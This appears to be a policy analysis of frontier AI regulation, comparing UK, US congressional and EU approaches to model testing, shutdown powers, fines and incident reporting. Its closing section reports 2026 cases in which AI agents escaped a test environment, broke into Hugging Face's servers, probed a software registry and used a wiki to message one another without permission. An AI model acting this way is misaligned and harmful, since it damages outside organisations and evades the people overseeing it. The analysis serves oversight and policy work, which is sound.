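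They do overlap, but Prime Minister Burnham meant the principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. At home he created a cabinet committee on AI and pointed to £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and the protection of public services. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His office announced no bill on frontier developers. When Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

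### The case for waiting

The UK has serious reasons to be careful with a voluntary system that has worked fairly well. AISI had weeks of access to Fable before its launch. The EU's AI Office, which was backed by a law but could not yet enforce it, had trouble getting any access to some frontier models. Developers may show more to researchers they trust than to officials who could use the findings against them. Some AISI staff might also leave if their work came to involve more litigation than research, and the government would struggle to replace them because it pays less than the companies.

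AISI also had far more testers and a strong technical reputation, which weakens the comparison with the EU. Legal duties don't seem to end cooperation. A lawyer for model providers described the AI Office's first year, when the duties were already binding, as very cooperative. In the nursing homes Braithwaite studied, the friendly inspectors who got tip-offs had the power to punish. Parliament could protect AISI's relationships with developers by giving the compulsory powers to a separate regulator, which could use them only when a developer refuses AISI. Developers might still be a little more guarded with AISI if they knew its findings could reach that regulator.

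A numerical example illustrates the committee's point about diverging interests. Suppose the hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion values AISI's goodwill and free expertise at $20 million per model. It will lend AISI a model for a test that costs it $5 million in staff time and delay. If the test finds something alarming and AISI asks for another month, the delay costs $100 million, and a developer interested only in money will refuse. Developers are therefore most likely to withhold consent after tests have found a serious problem, and AISI's good record on access is little evidence of what they would do then.

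Britain can regulate what foreign companies sell there, so another argument for waiting is too pessimistic. It holds that most frontier developers are American or Chinese and, in the committee's words, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The Online Safety Act already lets the regulator Ofcom fine foreign platforms up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. Narayan boasted in his speech of having stood up to "the richest man in the world", apparently a reference to the dispute with Elon Musk's X over sexualized images made by its chatbot.

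Market access alone gives Britain moderate leverage. If the country provided 4 percent of the hypothetical developer's revenue, a ban on all its models would cost the developer about $3.3 million a day and would have to last a month to cancel the gain from skipping a month of tests. The developer might also launch later in Britain, leaving AISI with no early access and British customers with older models. A fine of 10 percent of worldwide revenue would be $3 billion, enough to deter the developer if it thought the chance of punishment was more than about 3 percent. But the fine could be hard to collect if the developer had few assets in Britain.

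The American government is a bigger obstacle. Its June order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, as written, applied to AISI's British staff. A British law could not override such an order, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably comply with the American one. The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that American officials already have some influence over what AISI sees. An American order could block voluntary access too, so this obstacle limits what a statute could achieve but does little to weaken the case for one.

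On balance, the case for waiting is a persuasive reason not to make AISI an enforcer, but a much weaker reason not to give another body a reserve power. Waiting is also risky, since a bill would take months to pass and AISI's directors have warned that AI capabilities may advance faster than the ability to control them.

### What a law can do before it passes

A planned law can change behavior if companies think their conduct will affect its terms. Let G be what a developer gains by refusing AISI, C the cost to it of a stricter law, and Δq the amount by which its refusal raises the chance of that law. The prospect of legislation deters when

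Δq × C > G.

Refusing the extra month of tests gains the hypothetical developer $100 million. If a stricter law would cost it $600 million over several years, refusing is a mistake only if it raises the chance of that law by more than about 17 percentage points. One company's refusal might not do that. If the law would cost each of five developers $600 million, or $3 billion in total, a rise of just over 3 points would make the refusal a net loss for the industry. But the developer that refuses keeps the whole gain and bears only a fifth of the loss, so each company has less reason to cooperate than the industry does collectively.

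The threat also becomes less credible if ministers keep repeating it without acting. Labour's promise is more than two years old, and Narayan has said publicly that he doesn't want a bill for its own sake. AISI kept testing models after the bill stalled, which suggests developers cooperated mainly for other reasons, such as free expertise and good relations with a government that buys their products.

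Announcing a law can temporarily increase risk if the bill covers only "tomorrow's models", because developers then have a reason to release risky models before it takes effect. The EU created a mild version of this incentive by giving models already on the market in August 2025 two extra years to comply. British ministers could remove the incentive in the UK by announcing now that any future duties will apply to every frontier model still on sale when the law begins.

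Ministers could also ask Parliament for the power to require access to models, but wait to bring it into force until a developer refused AISI access. British acts often let ministers decide when a provision takes effect. A refusal would then have an almost immediate legal consequence, while companies that cooperated would notice little change.

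## Bills before the United States Congress

Members of the US Congress, unlike British ministers, published several bills on frontier AI in 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. Two of the bills would let a cabinet secretary shut down a model, and one of those would also override most of what New York, California and Illinois require of frontier developers.

### Telling the bills apart

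The bills are easy to confuse, partly because Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is behind two of them. He and Brian Schatz of Hawaii sponsor the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and make developers share new models with the government before releasing them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). On 29 September Schatz, Warner and a third Democrat, Andy Kim, tried to get the Senate to pass it without a debate. A Republican objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), and one objection is enough to stop a bill under that procedure. The mandatory-review bill that one senator blocked is therefore the Schatz–Warner bill, not a further proposal.

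Warner's other bill, the Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 21 days of access to a model before its release. It is part of a package he unveiled on 21 July, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyzes.

Both main House bills are bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It is one part of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft the pair had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October.

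| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer registers and publishes a safety framework and a report on the model | No filing, but the developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer registers the model and gives the NSA access for 21 days |
| Who evaluates | Outside auditors, plus licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Homeland Security checks that a developer has obeyed an order | NSA |
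| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Nobody |
| Showing needed | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has already occurred | None, as there is no power to stop a model |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | At least $100,000 a day |
| Appeal | Commerce Department hearing, then a federal district court | Petition to the Secretary, or a federal appeals court | No process for disputes over test results |

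### What the FRONTIER Act would add to the state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from New York law. A large developer could not build, release or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement listing its owners, offices and contacts, as New York requires. The fine for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

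The bill goes further than New York on safety frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them, so a developer would no longer have full control over the standard it must meet. It is uncertain how far those requirements could go. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls the rule-making power "narrow", and a developer could argue that officials may decide which topics a framework covers but not how many weeks of testing it promises.

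Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not withhold or delay a bad report.

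The developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, as under the White House accord. But the evaluator could lose its license if it stopped being independent or approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate. That risk, which the accord's auditors don't face, gives it a reason to report unfavorable findings. The bill weakens that incentive somewhat by protecting evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

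A developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator in writing what it will do about the recommendations, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the evaluator finds the response inadequate but the danger is not imminent, the bill sets no fine for carrying on regardless, though the Under Secretary's rules might add a duty to act. Publicity may have more effect, since the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. The hypothetical developer would lose $400 million in business from a public finding of missing tests, so it has much to fear from publication, although it would write the summary and make the redactions itself.

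### Fines by the day

The Schatz–Warner bill caps fines at $250,000 per violation per day, which the hypothetical developer earns in less than five minutes. The developer gained $100 million by skipping its month of safety tests, so a single violation would have to last 400 days for the fines to match that gain, or 800 days if the developer put its chance of punishment at 50 percent. Under the FRONTIER Act's $1 million maximum, the fines for one violation would reach $100 million in 100 days.

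Even these figures assume that the violation continues until the developer runs the tests. If a court decided that the violation ended after the 30 days when the tests should have taken place, the developer could owe at most $30 million for one violation under the FRONTIER Act and $7.5 million under the Schatz–Warner bill. The developer would then save money by skipping the tests, even if punishment were certain. A prosecutor could get a larger total by counting each missing test as a separate violation, so a clear rule on counting violations might matter more than a higher daily rate.

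Warner's Secure AI Act sets a minimum fine rather than a maximum, so a sympathetic judge could not reduce it to a token amount. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day that a model stays on the market without the guidance that NSA testing would have produced, but the government must first give the developer seven days to comply. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a minimum of $1 million a day in a 2025 bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

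Defying an order to shut down a model is a separate offense with higher fines, but a developer could still earn more from the model than it paid in fines. Suppose the model brought in a quarter of the hypothetical developer's revenue, or about $20.5 million a day. The fine for ignoring an order would be $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, about half of that revenue, while the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day would take nearly all of it. Open defiance is still unrealistic under the FRONTIER Act because anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and a court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation.

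### An order first or a judge first

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. A suspension order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing that there was no time.

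This provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary bears the burden of proof. To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings. The developer could ask a court to review the evidence only once there is a final order, and the judge would have to uphold the order unless it was arbitrary or unlawful.

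Under this bill, a developer could have to wait 45 days for a court to review the facts. The June order against Anthropic lasted 19 days, so it could have begun and ended before that review. The Secretary could also pick the hearing officer. Over the full 45 days, the hypothetical developer would lose about $925 million, slightly more than the EU's maximum fine.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give developers faster access to a court and the government a narrower power. A developer could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of an order. It could also ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident "has occurred", whereas Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill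 to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, interference with a shutdown, and a loss of control in which nobody is hurt. Anything that happens during structured testing is excluded, so if a test showed that an unreleased model could design a pathogen, the bill would not let Homeland Security stop its release.

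Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act sets much the same level of harm, and the two proposals differ mainly in who must be convinced before a model goes offline.

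A judge has no stake in the administration's quarrels with a company, and would probably have wanted more than the verbal evidence Anthropic said it received in June. But the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model, and a case that depends on classified intelligence is hard to argue quickly. If a court took ten days to decide, a suspension during that time would cost the hypothetical developer about $205 million. Counting only that loss, suspending the model before the ruling is worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion disaster in those ten days is above roughly 20 percent, or above 2 percent for a $10 billion disaster. Including customers' losses would raise both thresholds.

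The two versions differ less than they seem to, because American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. A bill could also let the Secretary issue an order immediately and have it lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it. That would probably be better than either current version.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress has to spell out the power, whatever form it takes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance, and whether a leading AI model may operate is arguably such a question. Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A president acting without a statute is in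 an even weaker position. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked Harry Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills because no law authorized it. An express power to suspend a frontier model would remove most of the doubt that surrounded the June order.

Congress cannot authorize what the First Amendment forbids. The nearest precedents for AI concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a license to export it was unconstitutional, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a judge's ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

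By that reasoning, model weights have a weaker claim than source code, because programmers learn from reading source code but nobody reads billions of weights. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better case than a company selling access to a running model. An order to suspend a model because it can break into power grids targets a function, so it has a fair chance of surviving in court, while an order based on the model's political answers would almost certainly fail.

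If courts treat some of this as speech, procedure will matter a great deal. The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof, and may hold up a film only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's draft easily meets that standard, but the FRONTIER Act's 45 days do not. The Act lets courts hear claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that a developer could challenge a particular order early on free speech grounds.

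The AI Kill Switch Act has a different weakness. It lets Homeland Security impose fines itself after a hearing, but in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud was entitled to a jury trial. The ruling may not extend to a new kind of safety violation, but a developer facing fines of $20 million a day would certainly cite it. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for penalties.

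### The override of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States would keep their general laws, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI under those laws. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act, where the maximum fine is well above what their own laws allow.

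Under the bill's wording, a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligation, which would defeat the purpose Trahan's office describes. The override also has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditors. Read literally, the bill would suspend California's framework duty months before anything replaced it. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that delays the override until the federal duties begin.

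Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not generally override state laws and would only exempt companies' submissions from state open-records laws.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the Senate to treat federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. The argument for a single national rule is that developers release the same model everywhere. This is a reasonable argument for replacing state laws with a federal law that is at least as strict, but a weak reason to remove them without a replacement, even for a year.

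### The argument over licensing

Under full licensing, no developer could release a model until an official approved it. The FRONTIER Act would require registration but no approval. King & Spalding describe the Secure AI Act as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, because the NSA's advice would not bind the developer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closer to full licensing. It would ban a developer from releasing a covered model, including as open source, unless the developer takes part in the federal evaluation program and hands over code, training data and weights on request.

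The most common objection to such systems is delay. If a new model added $5 million a day to the hypothetical developer's revenue, waiting 21 days for approval would cost it $105 million, about as much as the month of tests. Supporters can reply that access periods need not delay a release, because the NSA could test while the developer finished its own checks. This reply holds for the Secure AI Act, which would let the release go ahead even if the NSA had not finished. It is weaker for a true license, since an understaffed agency could hold up every developer at once. Automatic approval after a deadline would limit the delay, but an agency with too few testers might then let models be released without adequate testing.

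Large firms may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The bills use thresholds to limit this advantage. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent $10 billion on AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers only those earning at least $500 million a year from the technology. It is harder to prevent large firms from influencing the rules themselves. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with industry, according to reports cited by King & Spalding. Anthropic wrote its own bill, which safety advocates called weaker than the main one before Congress, in part because its evaluators would not need a license. A bill is not bad just because a company drafted it, but company authorship is a good reason to check the clause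 on evaluators first.

Companies also object that outsiders would see their secrets. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* warned that an "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their notes. The objection applies more strongly to the Secure AI Act, which would have companies give the NSA the weights and software needed to run the model, the same files a thief would want.

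The events of June make political misuse the hardest objection to dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model even if the department's Under Secretary for AI Security disagreed, and could limit the suspension to particular customers. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could severely damage it in 45 days. The reply is that the government already did something like this without a statute, and gave no reasons. The bill would require the Secretary to state the basis for an order, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order. It would also prohibit a second provisional order on the same facts.

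The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This is probably its most valuable protection for developers, but it depends on the grounds officials give. A future Commerce Secretary could send another export-control letter, cite foreign military use instead of catastrophic risk, and argue that the bill's procedure did not apply. The developer could respond that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but would have to prove it from the government's files.

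### After the November elections

Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, elected in November, and Warner has promised to keep pushing for his. King & Spalding thought in July that his proposals were unlikely to pass in their current form this session but might remain a focus in 2027.

The parties found some agreement before the elections. In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators were also negotiating a broader deal and, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), debated letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also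 have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, published six principles of her own (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

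Trump is still president after the elections, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills also need 60 votes, so in practice they need support from both parties. In the most likely bargain, companies would accept audits and incident reports in return for relief from state laws. Trump and six leading developers have already endorsed outside auditors in the White House accord.

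A bill that gives the government power to stop models looks harder to pass. The administration has shown that it can take a model offline with a letter, and the FRONTIER Act would require it to give reasons, meet deadlines and eventually defend its decision in court. A president who wants to act without those constraints has little reason to sign the bill unless a court first rules that the letter was unlawful.

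## The AI agent incidents of 2026 under each regime

In mid-2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Around the same time, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to the computers of three outside organizations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Brussels, California, Washington and London had very different powers to respond.

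### What OpenAI saw before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to raise the alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access by the end of the month. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. The leaders handling it did not realize that agents had been communicating with one another without permission. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

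The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 10 July. OpenAI agents looking for answers to a hacking test reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. It later conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

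On 11 September security researchers reported another incident, in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A few days earlier, the company had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board.

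### When a reporting clock would have started

Few governments required companies to report such events. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's SB 53 added another mandate in January 2026.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack one day after tracing it to its agents. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York will allow 72 hours from January. However, even the attack probably fell outside both states' definitions of an incident. The table shows how the same deadlines would have applied under a broader law that also covered escapes from a test.

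| Start of the clock | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| A team notices internet access (31 May at the latest) | 3 June | 15 June |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert (27 June) | 30 June | 12 July |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (20 July) | 23 July | 4 August |

Officials would have received a report before 10 July under a 72-hour deadline counted from any of the three earlier starting points, but under a 15-day deadline only if it was counted from the observation in May. The definition of an incident therefore mattered at least as much as the length of the deadline.

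An earlier report might still have changed nothing. Officials reading one on 8 July would have had two days to understand it and respond. OpenAI's own leaders had not yet grasped the problem, so the report might have described only an outage.

### Who had to be told

| | Duty to report the Hugging Face attack | Deadline | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, though lawyers disagree | "Without undue delay" | Formal requests to both companies by October, more questions in November |
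| California | No, according to KQED | 15 days for incidents the law covers | Investigation in August, subpoena in September, lawsuit in November |
| US federal government | None under an AI statute | None | FTC subpoenas to both companies in October |
| United Kingdom | None | None | Committee hearings in October, recommendations in November |

Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets the EU's deadline but gives no number of days. The Commission has published a template for the reports and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty to report was already in force during the attack, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August.

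OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI might have argued that it did not have to report the attack, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

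The mix of models may explain the difference. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had just launched, and a more capable research model it never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. If it had been the only model involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that a law about models on the market did not apply. The Commission could answer that a test stops being mere research once agents are running on another company's servers.

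### The incidents that OpenAI may not have reported

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office already knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly.

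News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the Austrian wiki incident to the Commission. KIberblick, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI filed a report on it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The two outlets may be describing different documents, for instance if OpenAI mentioned the wiki in an update to another report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report described by KIberblick had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

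The Act's confidentiality rules protect the contents of these reports, but they evidently do not stop the Commission from confirming that a report exists, as it did for Hugging Face. For Anthropic, Constantin mentions documents that the company gave the AI Office voluntarily, but these do not necessarily include a formal incident report.

When it is unclear whether an incident counts as serious, a developer can save money by not reporting it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost the hypothetical developer $30 million in extra scrutiny and delay. The developer estimates a 50 percent chance that outsiders will discover the incident, a 20 percent chance that the Commission would then consider it serious, and a 10 percent chance of a fine after that. Even if the fine were the $900 million maximum, the expected fine for not reporting would be $9 million, less than the cost of reporting.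 If the incident clearly counted as serious, the expected fine would be $45 million, and reporting would be cheaper.

In mid-September, after the RubyGems story, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. These disclosures were useful, but independent researchers had already exposed the RubyGems incident four months after it happened.

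### From a recall warning to a count of incidents

Europe's first response was muted. The Digital SME Alliance, a business group, called it "silence", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

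The Commission would not say whether its formal requests in August went to OpenAI or Anthropic. Because its policy is to talk to companies first, the two at the center of the incidents may have avoided a formal demand for several weeks.

Regnier took a much harder line on 11 September, the day the RubyGems research appeared. A journalist asked him about OpenAI's agents, and he said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

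A recall would have been a poor remedy for the Hugging Face attack. The research model was never on the market, and by late July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Recalling GPT-5.6 Sol would have punished OpenAI and its customers without changing how the company tested unreleased models. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, and later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. That is OpenAI's own figure, but it suggests that the main danger lay in the testing.

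The threat was more useful as pressure. Both companies later received formal requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the questions to advanced developers included whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape. That question suited the problem better than a recall because it concerned how companies contain a model during testing.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

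A working reporting system should already have given the Commission the numbers it asked for. The Commission still had to ask four months after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that neither incident reports nor its earlier requests had given it a complete count. Many of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges may have been too minor to report, but the Commission could judge that only if it knew about them.

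### California's confidential reports

If OpenAI or Anthropic voluntarily told California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident that SB 53 does not cover, the public might never learn of it. Such reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the absence of published reports does not show that the companies failed to inform the state.

The Attorney General could act without such a report because OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack. His general powers would have been much harder to use if it had not, since Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers.

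Private plaintiffs can also use the courts. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a suit alleging that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but it usually begins only after someone has been harmed or the facts are public.

### Washington and London

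No federal AI statute required either company to notify an agency. Agreements with CAISI cover model testing and do not replace a duty to report incidents inside a company. Intentionally breaking into a computer is a federal crime, but a prosecutor would have to find a person with the necessary intent, and OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The FTC's subpoenas came 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

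In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, yet OpenAI reported that the events did not affect the availability of its products. One difference that could justify treating the cases differently is that customers could use the Anthropic models, while the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal. But the government has published no criteria, so nobody outside it can tell whether officials drew that distinction.

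The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cites the attack as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything. The bill would probably not have required a report of the attack, because it excludes structured testing.

British officials knew something about one of the models involved because AISI had tested it. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, it cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. The finding was accurate and relevant, but ministers could not have learned from it that agents had escaped from a test in California. Any private warning to AISI would have been voluntary, and AISI would not have had to publish it. MPs could embarrass the companies at the parliamentary hearings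 in October, but they could not test a model or inspect a developer's logs.

### Pauses that no government ordered

OpenAI took the most disruptive steps itself. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from how well it performs tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Axios reported the announcement on 18 August and put the pause at two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company called the cost and the delay to its research significant.

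The pause in September was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

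There is no sign that any of the regimes required either pause, and most could not have done so.

- The European Commission had announced no evaluation, which it needs before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. Its power to withdraw products does not clearly extend to training an unreleased model.
- SB 53 contains no power to halt development. California asked a court for an order against OpenAI in November, about six weeks after the second pause had ended.
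- A federal export-control letter could have barred foreign employees from working with a model. It would have disrupted the training, but American staff could have continued.
- The UK had no power to stop either training or release.

The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would come closest. But the Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so any claim of imminent catastrophic risk would have rested on what the agents might do next.

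Government pressure may have influenced OpenAI even without an order. The September pause began nine days after Regnier mentioned recalls, and California was already investigating. But OpenAI gave a technical reason for the pause, and the timing alone does not show that officials caused it.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. It let two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood Research employee working with them investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. OpenAI could redact the report before publication, but METR reported that, apart from the redactions noted in it, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators could not set conditions for restarting the training. A regulator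 with power over development could have required OpenAI to prove that its new containment worked before resuming.

### Investigations without a penalty so far

By 6 December 2026, no authority had announced a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents. The Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal probes as early as that month, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). California had already sued OpenAI even though the state's incident law did not cover the attack, so the strength of a reporting law is a poor guide to how soon officials will go to court.

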